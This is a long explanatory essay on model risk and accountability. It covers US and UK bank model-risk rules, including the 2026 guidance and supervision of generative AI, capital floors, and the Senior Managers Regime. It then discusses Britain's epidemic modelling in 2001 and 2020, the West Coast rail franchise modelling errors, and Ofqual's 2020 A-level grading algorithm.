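The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing "to effect any change". But it is looser in several ways:

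- A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.
- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, if the bank tells users about the limitations and considers extra controls.

The last point is sensible in many situations, but an urgent business need is also how JPMorgan's traders would have described January 2012.

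### Whether the guidance covers generative AI

The April 2026 guidance applies to other AI models, but the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". So a bank that uses a statistical model to score loan applications has official principles for checking it, while a bank that asks a chatbot to assess the same applications has only a general instruction to use its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

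Examiners started asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that they had begun doing so in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for state examiners.

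On November 4 the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the government's new term for AI in general, which a recent executive order had adopted. The OCC wrote the framework mostly for generative and agentic AI. Examiners may look at what a bank allows a system to do, who monitors it, who is accountable for its use, and whether anyone independent challenges it.

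The framework's most useful idea is to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This fits the history of VaR, which used simple mathematics but had a great deal of authority. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. In late 2026, American examiners therefore have a list of questions about generative AI, but no specific standard that a bank's answers must meet.

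(The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and noted that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text. It did not name the human.)

### A floor under the models

Besides checking a model's quality, regulators can limit how much difference any model can make. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk calculation to banks' capital requirements. It uses data from a period of severe stress, which stops a calm year from halving the requirement.

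The Basel Committee later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. For the $100 million portfolio whose returns follow a bell curve, the two measures are nearly equal, with expected shortfall at $2.34 million and VaR at $2.33 million. For the trader selling insurance, expected shortfall is about $10 million and VaR is zero. Adoption has been slow. The European Union postponed the change until 2027, and Britain postponed the part that covers banks' own models until 2028.

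The floor dates from December 2017 and covers credit and other risks as well as trading. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its required capital depends, both with its own models and with the regulators' standard formulas. It must use at least 72.5 percent of the standard total, so its models can reduce that total by no more than 27.5 percent. If the standard total is $100 billion and the bank's models produce $55 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

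Good evidence showed that banks needed such a limit. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how large banks assessed the same borrowers, and found that differences in their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 percent. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks as they moved their loans, in stages, to capital rules that used the banks' own models. The models underestimated how many of those loans would default. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that loan officers knew they were riskier than the reported figures showed.

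It is too early to tell how well the floor works. In the European Union it started at 50 percent in 2025 and is 55 percent in 2026. Britain's version begins at 60 percent in January 2027, and both are due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. The United States has had its own floor since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under that floor, large banks cannot use their models to hold less capital than the standard American rules require. In 2023, American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk, but they dropped that version of the proposal after heavy opposition from the banks.

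A capital floor can require too much capital for loans that really are safe, and the standard formulas have errors of their own. But the floor does not depend on anyone noticing a bad assumption or having the courage to object.

### Named managers in Britain

None of these rules makes a specific person accountable when a model fails. After the crisis, British regulators fined only one senior executive of HBOS, a bank that had needed a government rescue. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", because responsibility was spread so widely that nobody could be held responsible.

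The response was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager of a bank, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators have to prove the failure, because Parliament removed a tougher version that would have made managers prove they had taken those steps.

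The Bank of England extended this to models in May 2024. Banks that use their own models to set capital must now give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, much as government departments had already begun naming owners for their important models. The Bank's definition of a model includes systems that produce qualitative results, so it can cover many uses of generative AI, which the American guidance leaves out.

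The evidence that the regime works is encouraging but limited. When the Bank of England evaluated it in 2020, a large majority of the firms surveyed said it had improved behavior, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator so. Fines have been rare. In 2025 the government proposed making the regime cheaper for firms while keeping its central idea of named managers with written responsibilities.

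The most relevant case concerns a computer system rather than a risk model. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

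## Epidemic models in Britain, 2001 and 2020

In the spring of 2001 the British government ordered the slaughter of healthy animals on thousands of farms because neighboring farms had foot-and-mouth disease. In March 2020 it told the whole country to stay at home because of Covid-19. Epidemic models supported both decisions, and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London worked on models for both.

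Ministers would probably not have ordered the 2001 cull without the modelers, so critics who say that a model determined the policy are close to right. Critics have said the same about the 2020 policy. Modeling did help change ministers' minds that year, but several models produced the same result, and the most famous one was published after the government had changed its policy.

### From infections to deaths

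An epidemic model starts from the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. R₀ is its value at the start, before anyone has become immune or changed their behavior. If nothing slows the epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, depends only on R₀:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

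The last term is one person's chance of escaping infection. Multiplying z by the population gives the number of infections, and multiplying that by the infection fatality rate gives the number of deaths.

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) assumed an R₀ of 2.4 and a fatality rate of 0.9 percent. With those numbers, the formula predicts that 88 percent of Great Britain's 65 million people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. The report also assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people would need a hospital bed, and that 30 percent of those would need about ten days in critical care. Those patients would need 7.5 million days of critical care in total, but the country could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds, or 450,000 days of care in three months.

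Imperial's own program, CovidSim, simulated individual people in homes, schools and workplaces, and also produced 510,000 deaths. (The exact match is partly luck, because fewer people caught the virus in the simulation, 81 percent, but slightly more of them died.)

The detail mattered more for estimating what restrictions would do. In CovidSim about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere, so each setting contributed about 0.8 to an R₀ of 2.4. The team assumed that social distancing would cut contacts elsewhere by 75 percent and at work by 25 percent, but raise contacts at home by 25 percent. If schools and workplaces cause equal numbers of infections, R becomes roughly 1.0 (home) + 0.7 (schools and workplaces) + 0.2 (elsewhere), or 1.9. The epidemic still grows, so the team had to combine several measures to stop it.

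### The 2001 cull

Vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in Essex on February 20, 2001. The standard response was to kill the animals on infected farms and on farms that had been in contact with them, but a month later cases were still rising quickly. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, brought together a group that included three modeling teams. One came from Imperial College, another came from Cambridge and Edinburgh, and the third worked with the agriculture ministry's vets, using a program from New Zealand.

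The models treated each farm much as CovidSim later treated a person, with infection more likely to pass between farms that were close together. An invented example shows why neighboring farms mattered. If each infected farm infects 1.5 others and faster slaughter cuts this to 1.2, the epidemic still grows. If killing the animals on neighboring farms also prevents 30 percent of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.84 and the epidemic dies out.

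All three teams supported some culling beyond infected farms, and the Imperial team argued for it most publicly. King brought the results to Tony Blair, the prime minister, who had taken personal charge of the crisis. In late March ministers adopted a rule that officials should kill animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighboring farms within 48. By the end of the epidemic in September, officials had killed the livestock on about 2,000 infected farms and 8,000 others.

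*Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models* (2006), by the veterinary scientists Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor, is the best-known attack on the modeling. They called the episode a warning about "scientific opportunism". They argued that the modelers had relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, used inaccurate livestock counts and made improbable assumptions about when infected animals pass on the virus. They pointed out that daily cases peaked at about the end of March, when the cull had just begun. Because infected animals take days to show symptoms, the cull could not have caused the peak.

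In reply, the modelers Michael Tildesley, Matt Keeling and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without the neighbor cull in *The Role of Pre-emptive Culling in the Control of Foot-and-Mouth Disease* (2009). In the simulations, fewer farms lost their animals with the cull, even though officials had tended to cull the lowest-risk neighboring farms first. They also found that the best amount of culling depended heavily on how far the virus travels between farms.

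The objection about timing seems right, so the neighbor cull does not deserve credit for turning the epidemic around. It may still have shortened the decline, but Tildesley and colleagues' evidence for that comes from the same kind of model that the vets distrusted, so it cannot settle the argument.

Iain Anderson, a businessman, led an official inquiry that reported in 2002. Blair had already abolished the agriculture ministry and moved its minister to a lesser job after the June 2001 election. The ministry and its minister were punished for the handling of the whole crisis, and it is hard to say how much the models contributed to that.

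### What Report 9 concluded

Imperial published Report 9 on March 16, 2020. Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1, with suppression, which pushes R below 1. The best mitigation package combined home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households, and social distancing for people over 70. In the model, this package halved the deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds, but that peak was still at least eight times what hospitals could supply.

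Suppression required distancing by everyone and other measures such as closing schools. The restrictions would have to be in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. The table compares the formula above with the team's results for two years.

| R₀ | Deaths by the formula, nothing done | Deaths in Report 9, nothing done | Deaths in Report 9, all measures |
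|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 470,000 | 410,000 | 8,300 |
| 2.2 | 490,000 | 460,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 510,000 | 13,000 |
| 2.6 | 530,000 | 550,000 | 16,000 |

(The last column assumes that distancing and school closures begin when more than 100 patients a week enter critical care with the virus.)

Suppression saves hundreds of thousands of lives in every row, so the choice between the strategies did not depend on knowing R₀ precisely. The figures in the last column were far too low. Almost 50,000 people died in England alone in the first wave, partly because the real restrictions came later in the epidemic than any the team had simulated.

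The estimate of 510,000 deaths was for a scenario in which nobody responded to the epidemic, which the team called unlikely. Modelers need such a baseline to estimate what a policy would achieve, but people have often quoted the number as a failed forecast.

Imperial's recommendation is easier to criticize. The team wrote that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time", but also said it had not considered the ethics or economics of either strategy. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "viable" meant keeping demand within the health service's capacity, which by then was the government's stated goal. A reader in March 2020 could easily have missed that the conclusion depended on a political goal.

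### What ministers had already decided

The official channel for such work was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brought together outside scientists and government experts. Its subgroup SPI-M-O compared the work of several modeling teams. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE and took its advice to ministers. Ferguson (2023) said in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that he never met or spoke to a minister during the pandemic.

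His statement and other inquiry evidence give this sequence for March 2020:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | SAGE sees results from two teams in which mitigation leaves hospitals far short of beds |
| March 10 | Ferguson asks Downing Street officials at SAGE if they know what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like |
| March 13 | Health service officials tell SAGE that hospitals could not cope under any mitigation scenario |
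| March 15 | Senior ministers meet, probably with Imperial's slides comparing the two strategies |
| March 16 | The government asks people to avoid social contact, and Imperial publishes Report 9 at 5 p.m. |
| March 18 | The government announces that schools will close |
| March 23 | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announces the lockdown |

According to Ferguson, Report 9 reflected a decision that the government had essentially made the day before. He had an interest in playing down his influence, but the dates support his account. Advisers in Downing Street had also warned Johnson on March 14 that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. The lockdown went further than anything in Report 9, which uses the word "lockdown" only once.

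The case did not depend on one model either. The other team on March 3, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, used a simpler kind of model and estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in an unchecked epidemic. Its published paper, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, projected that only periods of lockdown would bring R close to 1 or below it. Ferguson told the Inquiry that Imperial was never SAGE's only source of advice.

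Imperial's modeling still informed the change of strategy, as did the health service's answer on March 13 and new hospital data showing that the epidemic was further along than anyone had thought. Imperial's results had reached SAGE in stages since February, and its slides went to Vallance for the ministers' meeting. The published report came too late to inform the change and mostly explained it to the public.

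Before mid-March, assumptions about what the government would accept limited which policies modelers studied. Imperial had simulated very strict measures in a paper for SAGE on February 25. Whitty worried that such measures would push the epidemic into winter, so for the next two weeks SAGE asked for ways to flatten the peak. John Edmunds, who led LSHTM's team, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns because he was unsure they were politically acceptable. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Imperial's Steven Riley recalls that in February officials asked about school closures and worst cases, but not about the most plausible outcome or whether Britain could contain the virus.

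### Checking the code

Imperial had not released CovidSim's code when it published Report 9. The program had grown over more than a decade of work on influenza. When a tidied version went online in late April 2020, software engineers criticized it as unreliable, and some complained that two runs with the same settings could give different results.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist who helped run an independent code-checking scheme, reran the simulations that spring. Most of his numbers were within 5 percent of the published ones, and he issued a certificate of reproducibility. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to repeat the exercise. Eglen's check disposed of the claim that a programming error had produced the results, but it did not show that the results were correct.

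In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues put CovidSim through a harder test. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters had most of the influence on its output, and that uncertainty about those inputs could grow by up to 300 percent in the results. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the simulated deaths fitted the recorded ones poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the model's structure and choice of scenarios needed testing as well as its parameters.

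Ferguson accepted that his team had done too little sensitivity analysis, and blamed a lack of time. He argued that the main conclusion would have held even with a fatality rate of 0.3 percent. The arithmetic supports him. Under mitigation, CovidSim projected a peak of about 60,000 patients in critical care. If the disease were only a third as severe, there would still be 20,000 patients for 5,000 beds. The uncertainty that Edeling and colleagues found is a good reason to distrust CovidSim's exact death tolls, but it does little to weaken the case against mitigation.

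### The October chart and the December scenarios

On October 31, 2020, Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. Vallance showed a chart of possible daily deaths over the winter, with one curve rising above 4,000, about four times the peak of the first wave. Modelers had drawn up the curves weeks earlier as draft worst cases that assumed no new restrictions. By the day of the announcement, actual deaths were already far below the highest curve.

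*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Inquiry's report on political decisions, treats the chart as an example of a scenario that people mistook for a forecast. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, notes that the modelers took heavy criticism when reality did not match their "predictions". Johnson had already decided on the lockdown when the public saw the chart, so its purpose by then was to defend the decision.

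Outsiders quickly challenged the chart. The UK Statistics Authority criticized the government for presenting figures without their sources and assumptions, and a parliamentary committee questioned Vallance and Whitty on November 3. The decision to use the chart in the announcement was at least partly political, but Vallance, a scientist, apologized for it. He said he regretted it if he had not made clear that the curve was an old scenario.

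In December 2021 the argument was about who chooses the scenarios. As the Omicron variant spread, SPI-M-O published projections ranging from 600 to 6,000 deaths a day if the government did not tighten the rules. On Twitter, Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked SPI-M-O's co-chair Graham Medley why LSHTM's scenarios left out the possibility that Omicron was milder than earlier variants. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and explained that decision-makers were usually interested only in situations that required a decision.

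Officials have some reason to ask only about outcomes that would require restrictions, because a minister does not need a model to decide to do nothing. But the results will then always seem to call for restrictions, and ministers cannot weigh the harm of acting unnecessarily. Riley had complained about narrow questions in February 2020, when they led officials to do too little. In December 2021 the cabinet decided against new restrictions in England before Christmas, and deaths stayed well below the bottom of the published range.

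### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Hallett found that the phrase blurred the line between advice and policy, and hid ministers' responsibility by implying that scientists had told them what to do. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said ministers had used it as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Vallance thought they sometimes wanted to hide behind it.

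Some politicians disagreed. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had offered advice and politicians had then decided. Johnson said that from February 28 he had seen the limits of the phrase, although his government went on using it for weeks.

Hallett has the stronger argument, because the phrase had consequences for advisers who had not made the decisions. Public anger about the restrictions reached these advisers, whom voters could not remove. Hallett's statement in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* connects the impression that SAGE was in charge with the abuse and threats that some experts received. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in 2021, and police advised the deputy chief medical officer's family to leave home for a few days.

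Ministers can take responsibility for a decision only if they are able to question the advice. Vallance described Johnson in his diary as "bamboozled" in May 2020, and in July as unable to grasp doubling times, which show how fast an epidemic grows. If infections double every four days, waiting a week multiplies them by 3.4, and a prime minister who doesn't understand this will underestimate the harm done by waiting.

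Other ministers besides Johnson had trouble with the science, and he did look for other opinions. On September 20, 2020, he met with scientists who opposed new restrictions. But ministers had little direct contact with the modelers, and SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus view and left out minority opinions. The minutes for March 13 show few signs of the tense and sometimes heated meeting that Ferguson remembered.

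Hallett concluded that consensus had worked well on balance, because ministers faced with competing experts would have asked which one to believe. She recommended training ministers in basic modeling and recording in the minutes how confident the scientists are and why. Both would help, though a short course is unlikely to prepare a minister to challenge Vallance and Whitty when they agree.

### The missing economic model

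SAGE did not assess economic costs, and the government set up no equivalent body to do so. Ministers relied on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that it had modeled the effects of individual measures, such as how school closures would affect working parents. The Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or the cost of not having one.

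Her reason was that nobody could say how people would behave if the government did nothing and the virus spread. This is a real difficulty, but the epidemic modelers faced it too and published scenarios anyway. Hallett rejected the view that a combined economic and epidemic model was unworkable, and thought the Treasury had trusted its own abilities too much.

The gap mattered most in September 2020, when SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing for the chancellor called the idea "catastrophic" for the economy and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyze what would happen to the economy without a lockdown. In October Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

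Johnson sided with the Treasury until the end of October, even though SAGE had numerical estimates and the Treasury argued mostly in words. His choice contradicted an American official's remark in the 1970s that some numbers always beat no numbers. Without an economic model, nobody outside the Treasury could test its claim the way critics could test Imperial's.

Starmer (2025), by then prime minister, repeated the finding to Parliament on the day the Inquiry reported, saying that the advice had lacked "proper economic and social modelling". Hallett recommended that, in an emergency, governments publish their economic and social advice as well as their scientific advice. The UK government replied to her 19 recommendations in March 2026 and promised to track its commitments on an online dashboard.

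### The Inquiry's own modeled number

The most widely reported finding on November 20, 2025, also came from a model. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives an estimate of about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020, if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Hallett put the reduction at 48 percent. She rejected the claim that the lockdown was wrong, but thought faster action before March 16 might have made it shorter or even unnecessary.

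The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 lives matches one that Edward Knock, Ferguson and others at Imperial published in 2021. They estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. The Inquiry gave only the central figure in its announcement, even though it had criticised ministers in its report for overlooking the uncertainty in models.

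A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. If deaths are proportional to the number of infections when a lockdown begins, and infections double every d days, then:

share of deaths avoided = 1 − 2^(−7/d)

| Doubling time in the week before lockdown | Deaths avoided | Out of 48,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 70% | 34,000 |
| 7.4 days | 48% | 23,000 |
| 14 days | 29% | 14,000 |

The Inquiry's figure corresponds to infections roughly doubling between March 16 and 23, which means voluntary distancing had already slowed the epidemic. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, argued in 2021 that the pattern of later deaths suggests infections were already falling before March 23. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would still have saved lives, but probably many fewer than 23,000.

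Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain more generally that Hallett's reasoning "often takes premises at face value". Carl Heneghan was not a neutral observer, since he was one of the scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020. The complaint has some force for the 23,000 figure, which should have been given with a range and a named source. But the claim that delay led to more deaths is well supported, because infections were almost certainly rising for most of early March.

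### Did rival teams and published minutes keep ministers answerable?

Rival teams were better at catching mistakes in one team's model than mistakes they all shared. If CovidSim had contained a serious error, LSHTM's results would probably have exposed it. But the teams worked from much of the same early data and answered the same questions from officials, so in early March they agreed about the effects of mitigation and hardly discussed the alternative to it. Leon Danon, a member of SPI-M-O, thought that two institutions dominated the group and that this weakened its advice.

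Waiting for the teams to agree also took time. Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on February 11, but according to Ferguson, SPI-M-O did not include such estimates in its consensus statements until after March 1. SAGE then treated Imperial's estimate of about 1 percent as a worst case, though it turned out to be roughly right.

Journalists and the opposition could not use SAGE's minutes to hold ministers to account for the first lockdown, because the government did not publish them until May 29, 2020. The minutes were more useful in the autumn. On October 12 the government released those of the September 21 meeting, which showed that SAGE had listed a circuit breaker among measures for immediate consideration. Journalists and the opposition could now see that ministers were not simply following the science. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for a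 circuit breaker the next day, and Johnson had to defend rejecting one as his own decision. But the release came three weeks after the meeting, and even then Johnson did not change his mind until the end of the month.

Publication exposed the scientists to more scrutiny than the ministers faced. Anyone could read SAGE's papers and attack the modelers' assumptions, but the Treasury's advice and most discussions between ministers stayed secret. Johnson did not have to explain his decisions in detail under oath until December 2023, more than a year after he had left office for unrelated reasons. The Inquiry produced the fullest account of who decided what, but by law it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, so it has no power to impose consequences.

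## Britain's rules for government models and the 2020 exam grades

In 2013 the British government drew up rules for checking its computer models, after errors in one of them contributed to the failed award of a major rail franchise. Seven years later Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, used a statistical model to grade pupils who could not take exams because of Covid-19. The government abandoned the model's A-level grades, which determine university places, four days after pupils received them.

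Ofqual had carried out many of the technical checks that the rules required, but those checks could not settle whether it was right to hold grades down or who should be accountable for that decision.

### The West Coast rail franchise

On August 15, 2012, the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the West Coast trains from Virgin. Virgin went to court, and on October 3 the department cancelled the franchise competition. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists technical errors in a tool for calculating a loan among the reasons.

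Rail companies run franchises through subsidiaries with little money of their own, and a subsidiary that has promised the government too much can collapse in a recession. To guard against this, the department could require the parent company to promise a standby loan. It told bidders it would set the amount with a model containing 500 economic scenarios, raising the loan until the risk of failure was low enough. Its internal target was a failure rate of 4.4 percent, or 22 scenarios out of 500.

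Officials had built this model for a different job, which was to work out how the government and the operator should share the effects of booms and recessions. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes two serious errors in how they used it for loans:

- The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as the cash amounts that the companies would have to provide. This made the loans look almost 50 percent too small.
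- The model assumed that a 1 percent change in national income changed rail revenue by 1.4 percent, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8 percent. At the higher figure, some loans would have had to be two or three times as large. With the loans that the department actually required, about 30 percent of the scenarios could have ended in failure.

On June 27 a committee of officials looked at the model's figures for the loans but chose its own instead. After the consultants' final adjustments, the model's figure for Virgin was zero, but the committee asked Virgin for £40 million. It asked First for £190 million, less than the model's figure. None of the 14 officials in the room mentioned the published guidance, which committed them to using the model.

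In a briefing paper, officials then told the minister, Theresa Villiers, that they had calculated the size of the loan to keep the risk of failure at 4.4 percent. They had actually used their judgment, so the paper made a discretionary decision look like the model's output. Sam Laidlaw, the businessman who led the inquiry, did not say whether anyone meant to mislead her, and he found no evidence of bias against Virgin.

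Nobody was clearly responsible for the model. Three directors general shared responsibility for rail franchising, and witnesses disagreed about who had been in charge of the West Coast competition for part of 2012. The analysts who built the model apparently thought that checking whether its results made sense was someone else's job. Laidlaw found no record that anyone had audited the model. In July, outside reviewers had given the competition a green rating without examining how the department set the loans. According to Rail Technology Magazine, Laidlaw said "there was no ownership and no obvious route to escalate concerns."

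Laidlaw's inquiry could not settle who was personally to blame. He sat on the department's board, and the department barred his team from asking officials about their accountability because it was running separate disciplinary investigations. The department suspended some officials. Villiers had joined the cabinet in September, before the cancellation. Taxpayers lost at least £50 million, according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

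### A named owner for every important model

The government asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how well departments checked their other models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) reports that hundreds of models were influencing policy, and that checks varied widely within and between departments. Macpherson focused mainly on "business critical" models, in which an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage.

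He made eight recommendations, and several closely match what had gone wrong at the transport department. Each business-critical model should have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. Checks should be proportionate to the risk, so a model that helps award a contract worth billions needs more than a quick look by a colleague. When officials send a model's results to a minister, they should summarize the checks and confirm that the owner is satisfied with how they are using the results. If there was no time for proper checks, they should say so.

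These ideas resembled the guidance that American bank regulators had issued in 2011, but Macpherson put more emphasis on naming one responsible person. He also wanted departments to consider publishing lists of their models. In 2015 the government turned his recommendations into a practical guide for analysts, the Aqua Book (short for "analytical quality assurance").

Departments were slow to open their models to outsiders. Only some published lists of their models in the first few years, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years*. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers, though departments used six different definitions of "business critical". Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. Auditors found no public information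 about 45 of the 75 models they sampled, so people outside government could hardly hold the owners of those models to account.

### The minister's instruction

On March 18, 2020, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams. On March 31, in a letter to Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, he formally directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (Department for Education, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*).

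Williamson had good reasons for this. Teachers tend to be optimistic about their pupils, and some are more optimistic than others. If Ofqual had accepted teachers' grades unadjusted, pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out, and the class of 2020 would have had an advantage over pupils from other years. Universities would also have had to find room for many more applicants who met their offers.

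Ofqual (2020) replied on April 15 that it would "have due regard" to the direction and opened a public consultation on how to standardize the grades. The wording left some doubt about who was deciding. Williamson had set only the aim, which Ofqual treated as largely settled, and Ofqual had some freedom over the method.

### How rankings became grades

Schools gave the exam boards, which issue the grades, two things for each subject: the grade each pupil would most likely have earned in an exam, and a ranking of the pupils within each grade (FE News, 2020). Together, these put the whole class in order.

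Ofqual's method, which it called the direct centre-level performance approach, is the subject of a long chapter in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. For a large A-level class it worked like this:

1. Ofqual took the share of each grade that the school's pupils had earned in that subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
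3. It turned the shares into a number of places at each grade.
4. It filled the places from the top of the teachers' ranking down.
5. It set grade boundaries for the whole country, which kept the national results close to those of earlier years.

The adjustment in the second step was:

new share = past share + m × (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

Ofqual based the predictions on how pupils nationwide with similar GCSE results had done at A-level. The variable m is the proportion of 2020 pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find.

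In an invented example, a class of 20 attends a school where nobody has earned an A or A* (the top grade) in the subject for three years. Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, so m is 1. Pupils with this year's GCSE results typically earn 5 percentage points more As, and 5 points fewer Es, than pupils with the earlier classes' results. The example leaves out the final national step.

| Grade | Past share | Adjusted share | Places in a class of 20 | Teachers' grades |
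|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| D | 40% | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| E | 20% | 15% | 3 | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 pupils end up a grade below their teachers' assessment. The top pupil's teachers gave her an A* and ranked her first, which was the most they could do for her. No A* was available for the class, so she gets the only A. Without the GCSE adjustment, she would have received a B.

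Her own GCSE results would have helped her only a little, because they counted as one twentieth of the class's record. If 40 percent of pupils with GCSEs as good as hers earned an A*, she would have added 0.4 of an A* to the class's allowance, but she needed a whole one. A pupil with the same record at a school that regularly earned A*s would not have had this problem.

Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone where the typical class had five pupils or fewer, because the past results of so few pupils are a poor guide to how the next few will do. For classes of up to about 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's. In larger classes, it used teachers' judgments only to rank the pupils. If the same girl also studied music in a class of four, she would keep the A* her teachers gave her.

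The rule about class size was statistically sensible, but it favored richer families because small classes are more common in private schools. Nobody had designed it to do so. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

### From "robust" to "mutant" in 13 days

Pupils received their A-level grades on August 13. Ofqual's model had lowered almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments in England, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 3.5 percent of all assessments fell by two or more. Scotland had withdrawn the results of a similar system two days earlier.

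Boris Johnson called the English results "robust" and "dependable". Williamson had just promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam grades, and that day he sent Ofqual another formal direction (Williamson, 2020, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*). He then told The Times that there would be no U-turn. On August 17 he and Ofqual dropped the model. Each pupil would now receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, 2020, *Summer 2020 results analysis*). The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent in 2019.

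On August 26 Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The model had produced roughly the results Williamson asked for, although Johnson's phrase suggested they were unintended. It gave A or A* to about 28 percent of entries, a little above the 2019 figure.

His instruction largely determined how many pupils lost a grade, leaving the algorithm to determine which ones. Teachers had proposed As or A*s for about 38 percent of entries. Returning to the 2019 share would have meant taking away about a third of those grades. Ofqual allowed slightly more than that share but still took away about a quarter. Even a perfect model would have had to take away as many to meet the same total.

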